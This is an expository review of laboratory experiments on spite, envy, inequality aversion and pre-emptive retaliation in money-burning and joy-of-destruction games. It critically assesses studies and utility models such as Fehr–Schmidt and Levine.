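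A player who has less than another might burn the other's money out of spite or envy, so only burning by someone who is level or ahead is evidence against envy as the explanation. A money-burning game cannot separate envy from inequality aversion, because both motives lead players to burn money only when they are behind. A game that lets players give money away can separate them, because inequality aversion, unlike envy, can lead someone who is ahead to give.

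Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people like being ahead, which would make β negative. They leave these people out because they have almost no effect on the equilibrium in the bargaining, market and public goods experiments that the model is meant to explain. But such people can have a large effect in a money-burning game, where the player in the second row of the table pays to burn the other player's money if β is below −0.25.

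### Wanting a bigger lead

Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) does include people who like being ahead. In its model, a player puts one weight on the other player's payoff when behind and another when ahead, and puts the rest of the weight on their own payoff. In a two-player game, the first weight equals −α and the second equals β. Players with "competitive" preferences have negative weights in both positions, with the weight when behind at least as negative as the weight when ahead. They always want to do as well as possible compared with the other player, but they also care about their own money.

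Choices about money can't separate this from a spiteful preference when the two weights are equal. A spiteful player's utility, x − sy, can also be written as

(1 − s)x + s(x − y)

where x − y is the player's lead. Someone who wants the other player to have less and someone who wants a bigger lead will therefore make exactly the same choices. If the weights differ, a competitive player is more willing to burn when behind than when ahead.

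Charness and Rabin also point out a flaw in the evidence for inequality aversion. In an ultimatum game, a responder can hurt the proposer only by making the two players' payoffs more equal, and usually wants to do so only after a stingy offer. To separate dislike of inequality from retaliation, they ran 29 simple games, including some in which harming the other player made payoffs less equal. In total, 467 people made 1,697 decisions.

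Few people gave up money to reduce a richer player's payoff, and only a minority reduced it even when doing so was free. People harmed the other player without gaining anything themselves more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it, though Charness and Rabin acknowledge that other differences between the games could explain this. They also estimated that people, on average, put close to zero weight on the payoff of a richer player who had not mistreated them. This suggests little envy on average, although some individuals may still be very envious.

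### Burning undeserved gifts

Zizzo and Oswald's results suggest much more hostility. Of the 116 people who played their money-burning game in 1998, 62.5 per cent burned somebody's money, and the average player lost almost half their earnings. The richest players lost the most. Most burners burned at least as much from the richest of the other players as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the poorest. Zizzo and Oswald call this pattern rank egalitarianism. About 71 per cent of the burners among each group's two richest players followed it, as did 81 per cent of those among the two poorest.

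Rich players have more to lose, so even random burning would destroy more of their money. Zizzo and Oswald simulated random burning to see how much of the pattern this could explain. The average correlation between a player's wealth rank and how heavily others burned them was 0.16 in the simulations, compared with 0.58 in the experiment.

Players' choice of targets fits envy well, but their response to price does not. For groups of more than two, Fehr and Schmidt's function averages the gaps between a player and each of the others. A player who has two richer opponents and does not mind being ahead of the third will burn at a price of 0.02 if α is above about 0.06, but at a price of 0.25 only if α is above 1.5. Far fewer people should therefore burn at the higher price. Levine's estimates also imply a steep fall in the share of people who burn, from 72 per cent at a price of 0.1 to 20 per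 cent at 0.25, if players treat each other as average strangers.

Zizzo and Oswald found no significant relationship between the price of burning and whether players burned other players' money. But the average amount burned fell from about 940 units of experimental money at prices up to 0.1 to about 525 at 0.25. They had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most of the burning, yet players facing that price spent an average of almost 15 per cent of their own earnings on destroying other people's.

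Burning may have been free for players who expected to lose everything anyway, because the experimenters raised negative balances to zero. This probably explains little of the burning, since burners went bankrupt about as often as everyone else. Fear is a more serious problem. All four players could burn at once, so some may have attacked because they expected to be attacked.

*Money burning and rank egalitarianism with random dictators* (Zizzo, 2003) removed self-defence as a reason to burn other players' money. Everyone chose how much to burn, but the computer carried out the choices of only one player, picked at random, so nobody could both burn others' money and have their own burned. Almost half of the players still burned, and three quarters of the burners were rank egalitarian.

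*Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (Zizzo 2000), a working paper, gives more details of what appears to be the same experiment. There were 72 participants, and burners chose to destroy an average of about £6.60 each. Some 47 per cent of the players who had received the undeserved gifts burned money, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

Envy could explain some of the burning by favoured players, even though they were the rich ones. Each group had two favoured players, and the poorer could envy the richer, so only the richest player in a group had nobody to envy. If envy were the whole explanation, richer players should have burned less often, but Zizzo found no correlation between how much players had and whether they burned. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence against envy.

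### A test in all three positions

Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) tested this much more directly in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*. At the University of Rennes, they had 103 people, mostly students, choose whether to pay 10 points to destroy 50 of another person's. The victims could not retaliate, so the deciders had no reason to destroy points out of fear. Each decider made a series of choices, and the computer picked one at random to determine their pay, at eight points to the euro.

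In one choice, both people had 50 points. In six others, the decider had 50 and the victim had between 100 and 600, so the decider stayed behind whatever they did. Fifty-seven of the deciders also made choices in which they were ahead, with 70 to 600 points against the victim's 50. As in the strangers' choice, deciders gave up 0.2 points for each point they burned, so an inequality-averse person with α above 0.25 should have burned points only when behind.

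The deciders did nearly the opposite. They burned significantly more often when both had 50 than when they were behind. For example, 20 people burned when the other person also had 50 but not when the other had 100, while only three did the reverse. Among those who chose in every position, 26 burned more often when ahead and 12 more often when behind. At least a third of deciders burned when they were far ahead.

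Simple spite does not fit these results either, because a person with a fixed weight on the other's payoff would burn equally often in every position. People with competitive preferences in Charness and Rabin's sense would burn at least as often from behind as from ahead. A wish to come first could explain the peak at 50 points each, since that was the only choice in which burning changed who was ahead, but it can't explain why people who already had a huge lead burned so often.

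Burning may also have felt like a smaller sacrifice to people who were ahead, because ten points is a sixtieth of 600 but a fifth of 50. When the victim had 50 points, burning left them with nothing, which may appeal to some people more than taking 50 from someone who has 600.

A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that these differences fully explain the results. Abbink and colleagues offered another 56 people the same pairs of outcomes but described them as gains. In the first version, both people started with 50 points, and the decider could give up 10 to reduce the other person's points to 0. In the second, the decider started with 40 points and the other person with 0, and the decider could accept 10 more points for themselves and 50 for the other person. Refusing led to the same 40 and 0 as burning in the first version.

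People chose the harmful outcome about as often as before, in 24 per cent of cases compared with 25 per cent. But they no longer chose it most often when payoffs were equal, and now chose it more often when they were behind. Abbink and colleagues suggest that an opportunity to destroy makes people think competitively, while an opportunity to create makes them think about fairness. Neither the researchers nor the victims had expected this result, and the victims predicted in both versions that deciders would be envious.

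The payoffs were identical, so no utility function that depends only on the two final payoffs can explain the difference. An α estimated from ultimatum games may therefore predict destruction poorly. Abbink and colleagues note that theories of inequality aversion mostly draw on games about dividing or creating money, in which people can destroy it only as punishment.

### Sorting people into types

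People varied widely around these averages. In the destruction version, 39 per cent of those who made choices in all positions never burned anything, while others burned something most of the times they could. Choices in which a person's own payoff stays fixed can help to sort people into types. For example, a child might get 1 whatever happens and decide only how much another child gets.

| Type | Other child gets 1 or 0 | Other child gets 1 or 2 |
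|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Chooses 1 | Chooses 2 |
| Egalitarian | Chooses 1 | Chooses 1 |
| Spiteful | Chooses 0 | Chooses 1 |

Egalitarian and spiteful children both refuse to let the other child have 2. Only the choice between giving the other child 1 or 0 distinguishes them, because there the chooser cannot end up with less than the other child and so has no reason for envy.

In *The development of egalitarianism, altruism, spite and parochialism in childhood and adolescence*, Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013) used allocation choices to classify 717 people aged 8 to 17 as egalitarian, altruistic or spiteful. Among older participants, spiteful types were much less common, egalitarian types were less common, and altruistic types were much more common. Girls were more often egalitarian than boys and less often altruistic. Older teenagers seem more willing to let someone else have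 more, which suggests that both envy and spite weaken with age, at least when people have nothing to gain or lose.

### How the money was earned

All the utility functions above ignore where the money came from, but Zizzo and Oswald found signs that its source matters. Players who received no gifts burned gift money much more heavily than money that others had won by betting. The favoured players did the reverse, perhaps because they expected the others to burn their money. One wrote of having "fried them first". But the players who received gifts were also nearly always the richest, so Zizzo and Oswald could not cleanly separate resentment of the gifts from envy of the wealth.

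In Dietmar Fehr's experiment in *Is increasing inequality harmful?* (2018), people did a task in which those who worked harder usually earned more, but they could also cheat. Most of the money burning reduced inequality, as we would expect if people were envious, but greater inequality did not in itself lead to more burning. Jeon and Mago report that people burned more when they thought the inequality had arisen unfairly.

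Fehr and Schmidt's function can explain part of this. The price at which a player starts to burn depends on α, not the size of the gap, so a wider gap should not make more people burn. But those who do burn should destroy more, because they have a larger gap to close. The function does not predict that people will treat an unfair gap differently from a fair one of the same size.

*Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly burn undeserved money. The experiment compared 109 people who were behind through luck with 75 who were behind after a one-minute mouse-clicking contest. Only the poorer person could burn the other's money, by buying up to ten units of destruction, each costing 2.5 per cent of their own money. Buying all ten made the two payoffs equal.

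After the contest, 39 per cent burned, compared with 32 per cent when luck had decided. Celse had expected less burning after the contest, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who burned after the contest destroyed significantly more, buying an average of 6.4 units compared with 3.3. Celse suggests that envy is stronger when people have tried and failed.

The contest may not have seemed fair, though. The computer assigned the roles at random, and the person who could burn could earn at most €16, while the other could earn up to €32. Clicking a mouse for a minute also probably doesn't make anyone feel that a rival deserves more. The luck result also fits poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's function. It is linear, like the simple spite formula, so anyone who burns at all should buy all ten units, but these burners bought about a third of that on average.

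### Workers who used a language model

A better way to test whether people burn undeserved money is to keep the payoffs fixed and change only how the victim earned them. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, did this with workers who counted emojis in five pictures. Some workers could look up answers from a large language model. The researchers gave 491 people in Britain 40 tokens each, worth a penny apiece, and let them pay 1 token to destroy 5 tokens of a worker's bonus. The participants saw only workers who had got every answer right and so had a bonus of 100 tokens.

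On average, people destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model. They destroyed 14 per cent if the worker had used it for one picture, 25 per cent for three and 36 per cent for all five. Workers who had access but did not use it lost no more than those without access, though people destroyed slightly more when they had only the worker's claim not to have used it.

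The gap between 40 and 100 tokens was the same every time, so neither envy nor a fixed spiteful preference can explain why people burned more than three times as much from the heaviest users. The burners may not even have been behind, since they stood to receive £2.65 in total, including fixed fees, compared with £2 for a worker. People who rated a worker as lazier also tended to burn more of that worker's money, so they probably thought the heavy users had not earned their bonus.

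These acts are spite in terms of payoffs, but the motive looks more like punishment for taking a shortcut. Each person judged 13 workers who differed mainly in how much they had used the model, which may have made that difference seem more important and so increased the effect.

### How far envy goes

Envy is a good explanation of whom people target when they are behind. It explains why Zizzo and Oswald's players targeted the richest and why most of the burning in Dietmar Fehr's experiment reduced inequality. Neither result requires us to assume that people enjoy another's loss for its own sake.

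Envy cannot explain why people in Rennes paid to ruin someone who had no more than they did and could not hurt them. Some kind of spiteful or competitive preference is a more natural explanation, but it must depend on how the choice is described. The extra burning of language-model users' bonuses needs a different explanation, because people cared about how the victim had earned the money. Neither envy nor resentment of undeserved money can explain destruction in the joy-of-destruction game, provided the players earned their equal endowments in the same way.

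## Experiments on unprovoked destruction of money

In a joy-of-destruction game, players gain no money by destroying a partner's money, and they have no earlier wrong to punish or inequality to reduce. A player who destroys anyway might enjoy the harm, but might also want to end up with more money than the partner, expect the partner to attack, be bored, or think the experimenter wants destruction. If destruction is free, the player may be indifferent. Experimenters have tried to rule out these other reasons, with mixed success.

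### Open and hidden destruction

Abbink and Sadrieh ran their game with 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University. In each round, each student received a random number of questionnaires about magazine advertisements, from one to three, and earned a fixed payment for each. The student then chose how much of their partner's income to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents in steps of 10 cents. The questionnaires took up most of the time so that destroying money would not look like the purpose of the session.

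In the open treatment, players earned 80 cents per questionnaire and learned exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden treatment, each player also lost a random amount from zero to €1.60 every round, in equally likely 10-cent steps, and saw only their total loss. This treatment paid €1.20 per questionnaire. Players completed two per round on average, so the extra pay came to 80 cents a round, equal to the average random loss.

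Random losses did not always hide a player's destruction, because a total loss above €1.60 meant that the partner had destroyed some of the money. A player who destroyed 10 cents had a 1 in 17 chance of being detected this way, and a player who destroyed the full 80 cents had an 8 in 17 chance.

In the open treatment, players destroyed something in 8.5 per cent of their decisions. Some destruction occurred in the early rounds, but victims retaliated immediately and it soon faded. In the hidden treatment, players destroyed something in 39.4 per cent of decisions, with no downward trend over the eight rounds, and they destroyed 20.4 per cent of the maximum possible. The treatments already differed significantly in the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance. Destruction rose sharply in both treatments in the last round.

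Abbink and Sadrieh tested whether envy or revenge could explain the hidden destruction. Someone with only one questionnaire had a two in three chance of being poorer than their partner, so envious players should have destroyed most when they had one. But players with one questionnaire destroyed 14 cents on average, those with two destroyed 22, and those with three destroyed 13, and none of these differences was significant. Players who had just suffered a large loss did not destroy more than others.

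Abbink and Sadrieh infer from this that people take pleasure in being nasty. They think players in the open treatment held back out of fear of retaliation, not kindness. The jump in the last round fits this account, because it was too late to retaliate.

Destruction was free, so a purely selfish player in the hidden treatment had little reason to choose either way. In the open treatment, the same player had good reason not to destroy money until the last round, because the partner might retaliate. Indifferent players could therefore produce much the same pattern as nasty ones, whereas the inference assumes that indifferent players would leave the money alone.

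The amounts destroyed don't rule out random choices. A player who picks one of the nine possible amounts at random destroys something eight times out of nine, and 40 cents on average. If players had made 44 per cent of the hidden decisions at random and destroyed nothing in the rest, they would have destroyed something 39 per cent of the time and 22 per cent of the maximum overall. Both figures are close to what Abbink and Sadrieh found. With only 20 pairs of students across both treatments, it would be hard to distinguish random choice from spite.

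It is also unclear what the players would have been enjoying. Jeon and Mago distinguish pleasure in the destructive act itself from pleasure that grows with the damage. The simple spite formula includes only the second kind, which implies that anyone who can destroy for free and chooses to do so will destroy the full 80 cents. Players who destroyed anything in the hidden treatment destroyed about 41 cents on average. Some may have destroyed less to avoid detection, but players who enjoyed the act itself would also have had no need to destroy much.

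### Paying to destroy in a single round

Abbink and Herrmann had players meet only once, to rule out retaliation, and pay 1 unit to destroy 5 units of their partner's money, to rule out indifference. They kept the comparison between open and hidden destruction. In the hidden treatment, chance might destroy the partner's money anyway, so the partner could not be sure who was responsible.

| | Abbink and Sadrieh | Abbink and Herrmann |
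|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 10 open, 8 hidden | 1 |
| Price of harm | 0 | 0.2 |
| Destruction when open | 8.5% of decisions | 10% of players |
| Destruction when hidden | 39.4% of decisions | 25.8% of players |

About a quarter of players paid to harm a stranger when chance could take the blame, but only a tenth did when the victim would know. Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, since the game ended after one round. Abbink and Herrmann suggest that being nasty has a moral cost, and that hiding the act lowers it. A moral cost is the guilt or shame that someone feels about doing wrong, treated as if it were an extra payment. If this cost is worth m to a player, then paying 1 to destroy 5 is worthwhile only if

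5s > 1 + m

where s is the strength of the player's spite. If m = 1, only people with s above 0.4 would destroy, instead of everyone above 0.2. On this reading, roughly 16 per cent of players had enough spite to destroy when they could hide it but not when the victim would know.

Chance also raised the price of harm in the hidden treatment, which strengthens this reading. If chance would have destroyed the partner's 5 one time in three, a player who pays 1 adds only 3.33 to the partner's expected loss, so each unit of harm costs 0.3 instead of 0.2. Someone who cared only about money and the partner's loss would be less willing to pay in the hidden treatment, yet more people paid.

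Jeon and Mago compare the result to dictator games in which people give less when they have an excuse for being selfish. The excuse could matter because players care what the victim thinks, even though the victim will never know who they are. It could also matter because players care about their self-image and find it easier to do harm that might have happened anyway. The hidden treatment eases both concerns, so it cannot show which matters more. A later experiment failed to replicate the gap between open and hidden destruction, so moral concerns may restrain people less than these figures suggest.

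The results also bear on Levine and Rotemberg's disagreement about unprovoked harm. Levine's estimates imply that 72 per cent of people would pay a price of 0.2 to harm an average stranger, far more than did so in either treatment. But most of these people are Levine's "normal" type, who gains 1.1 from the stranger's loss and pays 1, so a moral reluctance worth just over 0.1 would stop them. That would leave only the spiteful 20 per cent, for whom the harm is worth 3.45. This is not far from the 25.8 per cent who destroyed money in the hidden treatment, though it is twice the share who did so in the open one. Rotemberg's model predicts almost no destruction in either treatment, so it can fit these results only if the players had some other reason to destroy money.

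### Repeated chances to harm in secret

A one-round experiment can't show whether the same people would be spiteful again, because each player makes only one decision. Kimbrough and Reiss gave 48 students at Maastricht University repeated chances to harm others at no cost to themselves in 16 auctions, each with three bidders.

Everyone submitted an initial bid for each item. Kimbrough and Reiss later announced the highest initial bid in each auction, and everyone then submitted a final bid no lower than their initial one. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. Anyone who did not win could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price.

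Suppose the highest initial bid is 100 and another bidder has bid 60. Raising the lower bid to 99 can't win the auction, because the leader can't go below 100, but it may force the leader to pay 99 instead of 60. Kimbrough and Reiss measured spitefulness as the actual increase divided by the largest increase that could not win the auction, so staying at 60 scores 0 and going up to 99 scores 1. The leader never learns what the second-highest initial bid was, so they can't tell whether somebody pushed up the price on purpose.

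This removes the usual risk of spiteful bidding, which is ending up with the item. It also lets the experimenters compare how much harm people did with how much they could have done.

Of the 768 final bids, 383 were too low to beat the highest initial bid. Nearly 70 per cent of these did either no harm or the most harm possible. The amount of money at stake for the winner made no difference, and men and women behaved alike. Bidders were also no more spiteful when the fixed price was high, although a high price left them with less profit and so more reason to envy the winner.

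The maximum bids fit the simple spite formula. Kimbrough and Reiss also argue that indifferent bidders would have spread their bids evenly over the range, and the actual bids were not spread this way. Indifference is therefore a less likely explanation here than in Abbink and Sadrieh's game. It is still possible, because some indifferent people may leave their bid alone to save effort, while others may type the number just below the one they were shown.

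Some bidders might have raised their bids for reasons other than spite. For example, someone who had bid too cautiously at first might go up to what the item was worth to them, or to the fixed price at which they could buy it later, without caring what the winner paid. Kimbrough and Reiss compared the final bids with both amounts and found that neither explained them.

Forty-five of the students had at least one chance to do harm without trying to win. Five did the maximum harm every time and six never did any. Thirteen did the maximum at least half the time, and fourteen did none at least half the time. Levine's estimates would again predict more spite, with 72 per cent of people doing the maximum whenever it is free.

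Kimbrough and Reiss classify 73.3 per cent of these students as consistent, but their test is lenient. They call a person inconsistent only if their spitefulness rose or fell significantly during the auctions. Each person made only eight or nine relevant bids on average, so only a strong trend would be significant. Somebody who switched back and forth between no harm and maximum harm could also pass as consistent. The eleven people who did the same thing at every opportunity, about a quarter of the group, are better evidence of a stable disposition.

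Of the twelve people whose behaviour changed significantly, ten became more spiteful. They may have learned from the results of earlier auctions that they could push up the price without being caught. Harmful bids did not disappear with practice, as they probably would have if they had been mistakes.

### Boredom

Participants in laboratory experiments may destroy money out of boredom, because they have agreed to stay until the end and may have nothing more interesting to do. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer (2022), in *How to prevent destruction*, tested this with a four-player game. They varied whether players had another task alongside the game, and whether the instructions described the money in the usual way or as the group's shared property.

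Players destroyed a substantial amount of money when the game was described in the usual way and they had no other task. They destroyed much less when given something else to do, and Jeon and Mago report that destruction fell to almost zero when players were told that the money was common property.

These players were probably not trying to get ahead of the others, because destroying money cost the destroyer as much as it cost each of them. Boredom is a more plausible explanation. In most other experiments, destruction is cheap for the destroyer, so the two motives are harder to tell apart.

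Abbink and Sadrieh also had their students rate advertisements, but the students did this before deciding how much to destroy and had no other task during the decision. Boredom could therefore account for some of the destruction in that experiment, and bored people might well prefer destruction that nobody can trace. Boredom is a less natural explanation of Abbink and Herrmann's results, because their players had only one decision to make and had to pay to destroy money.

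Boredom does not easily explain the effect of the communal description, since renaming the money does not make a session more interesting. Jeon and Mago suggest that presenting destruction as a purchase makes people think of it as a market transaction, in which anybody who pays the price may do as they like. Describing the money as common property instead draws attention to what everyone loses. Participants may also take the description as a hint about how the experimenter expects them to behave. In either case, the wish to destroy seems to have been weak enough for a change of wording to overcome it. People in Rennes similarly responded differently when the same payoffs came from creating money instead of destroying it.

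### What the experimenter might want

Participants who are given a way to destroy money may assume that the experimenter wants them to use it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment is less open to this objection than most. They designed it to study how prices form in auctions and told participants that they were buying goods for resale, so participants had to work out for themselves that they could use a bid to hurt someone.

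The experimenter's presence could also reduce destruction, if people behave better when they think someone is watching. Vorlaufer (2019), in *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, compared three levels of privacy in rural Namibia. About half of the 480 participants played one round of the joy-of-destruction game. Each player had 20 points, worth about $1.50, and could pay 2 points to destroy 10 of a partner's, according to an earlier version of the paper in Vorlaufer's dissertation, *Three Essays on Environment and Development* (2018).

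Everyone marked their decision alone in a booth. Under the most anonymous procedure, players locked their decision sheets in numbered boxes and later collected their pay from the same boxes, so the experimenters never learned who had chosen what. A second procedure looked almost the same, but the experimenters could later use identification numbers to link players to their decisions. Under the third, players had to tell an experimenter their decision face to face. Jeon and Mago give the published results.

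| What the experimenters could find out | Players who destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nobody's individual decision | 19.4% |
| Individual decisions, later, from identification numbers | 29.8% |
| Individual decisions, face to face | 15.8% |

If people had destroyed money to please the experimenter, the third group should have destroyed the most, but it destroyed the least. Vorlaufer found no significant difference in destruction between complete anonymity and identification numbers. Having to admit destruction in person reduced it significantly in only one of the two comparisons, so even the evidence that people behave better in front of an experimenter is mixed.

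The strict procedure did not work perfectly. According to the dissertation, 36 of the 157 people in the two groups that used boxes needed help with them, so an experimenter joined them in the booth. Those who needed help were mostly older and had less schooling. Privacy also can't remove every demand effect, because people who are sure that nobody will ever identify them may still infer from the option to destroy money that the game is about destroying it.

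### Small stakes

People might also destroy money because the sums are too small to take seriously. Abbink and Sadrieh's players could destroy at most 80 cents a round. Kimbrough and Reiss paid each student for only two of the 16 auctions, at one euro per 100 units. A bidder who pushed the price up from 60 to 99 units therefore had a one in eight chance of costing the winner 39 cents.

In the simple spite formula, only the cost per unit of damage matters, so multiplying both the cost and the damage by a hundred should change nothing. But someone who enjoys the act itself, and values that thrill at 20 cents, would pay 10 cents for it but not 10 euros. Raising the stakes could therefore help distinguish a passing amusement from a lasting wish to see others lose.

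Masclet and Rebiere (2023) compared decisions about real and hypothetical money in three games, including a money-burning game. People burned somewhat more when the money was hypothetical, according to Jeon and Mago. But in both cases they responded in the same direction when the price of burning changed or when players started with different amounts. *Do Real Stakes Always Matter?*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that participants were adult professionals in continuing education, so the pattern is not confined to undergraduates.

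The response to price suggests that people were thinking about what they did, even when no real money was at stake. They destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they still destroyed some. However, comparing no money with a small amount is weak evidence of what people would do with large amounts. Someone who would pay 20 cents to destroy a stranger's euro might not pay 20 euros to destroy a hundred. Vorlaufer's dissertation suggests that lower stakes may be why an earlier experiment in southern Namibia found more destruction, but people there may also have differed in other ways.

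### Expecting to be harmed

Boredom, demand effects and low stakes probably explain some of the destruction, but none of them explains very well why a quarter of Abbink and Herrmann's players paid to harm a stranger. Some players may have been retaliating in advance. In both of the joy-of-destruction games that Abbink helped to design, each player can harm the other. Destroying the partner's money does not protect one's own, but a player who expects to lose 5 may want to make sure the partner loses money too.

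Abbink and Sadrieh call this pre-emptive retaliation. People can destroy money for this reason without enjoying harm themselves, as long as they believe that others enjoy it. Rotemberg's mildly altruistic people could then also destroy a stranger's money, if they can get angry about harm that has not happened yet.

Even Kimbrough and Reiss's auctions do not rule out such a motive. A winner who paid a high price could not know that a rival had pushed it up, but could easily suspect it and might then do the same to the next winner. That would also explain why most people whose behaviour changed became more spiteful.

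Letting only one player destroy money would remove the fear of attack. Researchers can also ask players what they would do if they knew their partner's choice. Staněk and colleagues found that most participants would burn their partner's money only if they believed the partner would burn theirs.

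## Fear and retaliation as motives for destruction

People who destroy money only because they expect their partner to do so face a different game from people who enjoy the harm. In Staněk and colleagues' version, two players start with 60 Czech crowns each and decide at the same time whether to destroy 30 of the other's, at no cost to themselves. Under the simple spite formula, destroying raises a spiteful player's utility by 30s whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant choice. Players who dislike inequality, or who return kindness for kindness and harm for harm, do best by copying their partner.

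### Two reasons to copy a partner

With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, where α measures dislike of being behind and β dislike of being ahead, the player's utility is:

| | Partner leaves the money alone | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player leaves the money alone** | 60 | 30 − 30α |
| **Player destroys** | 60 − 30β | 30 |

If the partner doesn't destroy, destroying puts the player 30 ahead, which they dislike. If the partner does destroy, holding back leaves the player 30 behind, which they dislike at least as much. Copying the partner is therefore best when α and β are both positive. Two such players are in a coordination game, with one equilibrium where neither destroys and another where both do.

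Since the players choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. A player who thinks the partner will destroy with probability p does better by destroying when p is greater than β/(α + β), where α is how much the player minds being behind and β is how much they mind being ahead. Someone who minds being behind three times as much as being ahead will destroy if they see more than a 25 per cent chance of being attacked. A purely envious player, with β = 0, will destroy if they see any chance of it.

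For reciprocity, Staněk and colleagues borrow a formula from Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg:

utility = own payoff + θ × player's kindness × partner's kindness

Here θ (theta) is positive and measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. A person's kindness is the payoff they give the other player minus the average of the payoffs they could have given. Each player can leave the other with 60 or 30, which average 45, so leaving the money alone has a kindness of 15 and destroying it has a kindness of −15. This gives:

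| | Partner leaves the money alone | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player leaves the money alone** | 60 + 225θ | 30 − 225θ |
| **Player destroys** | 60 − 225θ | 30 + 225θ |

Again the player does best by copying the partner, because the product of their kindness values is positive when both are kind or both are unkind. If the player thinks the partner will destroy with probability p, the partner's expected kindness is 15 − 30p, which is negative when p is above one half. A reciprocal player therefore destroys only if they think the partner is more likely than not to do so, however large θ is.

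Both kinds of player prefer mutual peace to mutual destruction. Two people with no wish to hurt anyone can still destroy each other's money just because each expects the other to.

### Sorting 300 students

Staněk and colleagues used these predictions to sort 300 Czech and Slovak undergraduates by motive. The students played the standard game above, in which 60 crowns was worth about €2.30, or half an hour's pay for unskilled student work. They also made two other decisions.

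In one variant of the game, the researchers matched students with new partners and asked each student what they would do if their partner had destroyed money in the standard game, and what they would do if their partner had not. The computer then picked one student in each pair and carried out the answer that matched the partner's earlier choice, along with that choice. Because students answered for both cases, they did not have to guess what their partner would do.

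In the other, each student had 30 crowns and could destroy 30 of the 60 crowns belonging to an inactive person in a different session. An inequality-averse student would do this to make the two amounts equal. A reciprocal student had nothing to retaliate for, since the inactive person could not affect anyone's payoff.

Only one of the three decisions, picked at random, counted towards a student's pay. Students read the instructions for each decision only when they reached it and learned no results until the end.

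| Type | If the partner destroyed | If the partner did not | Richer, inactive person | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never destroys | Leaves money alone | Leaves money alone | Leaves money alone | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Destroys | Leaves money alone | Leaves money alone | 45% |
| Inequality-averse | Destroys | Leaves money alone | Destroys | 6% |
| Spiteful | Destroys | Destroys | Destroys | 1.7% |

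The other 2 per cent gave inconsistent answers. For instance, some destroyed money in the standard game but then chose not to destroy any, no matter what the partner had done.

Nearly half the students were reciprocal, but few of them destroyed anything in the standard game. Only 26 students (8.6 per cent of the total) destroyed money. Fifteen of these were reciprocal, five were spiteful, two were inequality-averse, and the other four must have been inconsistent. There were only five spiteful students in total, so all of them destroyed money, compared with one in nine of the 135 reciprocal students. Most of the reciprocal students presumably expected their partner to be peaceful, and they were usually right.

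These results are hard to reconcile with Levine's estimates. In Levine's model, somebody who leaves the money alone is probably an altruist, and the "normal" type puts a weight of about −0.06 on an altruist's payoff. That weight makes free destruction worthwhile, so 72 per cent of people should destroy the money of a partner they know to be peaceful. At most 11 of the 300 students did, even counting everyone who was inconsistent. Moral reluctance might again hold back the normal type, but not Levine's spiteful 20 per cent, for whom destroying an altruist's 30 crowns is worth about 16 crowns. The students look much more like the people in Rotemberg's model, who are mildly altruistic until someone provokes them.

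### How far to trust the sorting

Destruction was free, which probably makes reciprocity look more common than it would if people had to pay. At a price of 0.2, retaliating would cost 6 crowns, and only students with θ above 1/75 would do it even if they were sure their partner had destroyed. Inequality-averse students would need an α above 0.25 to destroy. Staněk and colleagues tried this price on 20 people and free destruction on another 20, and chose the free version because people's choices varied more with it.

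Staněk and colleagues argue that purely selfish students, who are indifferent when harm is free, would mostly have given inconsistent answers, and very few students did. But an indifferent student who always left the money alone, perhaps because it was less effort, would count as someone who never destroys. Asking about a destructive partner and a peaceful one together may also have suggested that they deserved different treatment.

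A student who cared only about rank would also count as spiteful. In the standard game, destroying puts a student ahead of a peaceful partner and level with a destructive one. It also brings the student level with the richer, inactive person.

Only five students were spiteful, so the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4 per cent. These five scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which suggests that the label captures a real trait, but that result is based on the same small group. Almost two thirds of the sample studied economics or business, and all were between 19 and 30, so other populations may well differ.

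Staněk and colleagues also ran the standard game in open and hidden versions. In the hidden version, each player had a one in three chance of ending up with only 30 crowns whatever their partner did. Students destroyed about equally often in both versions, although the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Abbink and Herrmann had found. Staněk and colleagues see this as a hint that students had motives other than spite. The result seems to be better evidence about moral costs than about motives, since shame at being found out could restrain a reciprocal player as well as a spiteful one. But Abbink and Herrmann's players had to pay to destroy, and Staněk's students had already played another game, so the two experiments may have tested somewhat different things.

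### What destroyers expected

Abbink and Herrmann asked their players whether they expected to lose money to their partner. Jeon and Mago report that 85.7 per cent of those who destroyed money in the open treatment expected such a loss, as did 56.3 per cent in the hidden treatment. Combined with the overall rates of destruction, these figures imply that about 1.4 per cent of all players in the open treatment and about 11 per cent in the hidden one paid to harm someone from whom they expected no harm.

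Players who expected harm may not have been retaliating. People often assume that others are like themselves, so a spiteful player who would have chosen destruction anyway may expect spite from a partner. A player who feels guilty about attacking may also justify it by saying they expected an attack.

The evidence from Staněk's students is less open to this objection because it comes from the 153 who had said they would copy their partner. Their chance of destroying was about half a percentage point higher for each extra percentage point of destruction they expected. Among students with the same expectations, those with less empathy destroyed more often.

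These expectations are harder to interpret because the payment rule printed in the article does not reward honesty. The students could win 30 crowns for a good forecast, but someone who thought their partner had a 30 per cent chance of destroying would win with a probability of about 50 per cent by saying so and 70 per cent by answering zero. The rule may be a misprint, but if it isn't, some students may have given answers more extreme than their beliefs.

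A better test varies whether people have reason to expect an attack. In *Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments*, Jauernig and Uhl (2019) let people who had just competed against each other commit to not destroying the other's money, and each could see whether the other had committed. Pre-emptive retaliation makes sense only against a player who can still attack, whereas a spiteful player should be just as willing to harm someone who has given up that ability.

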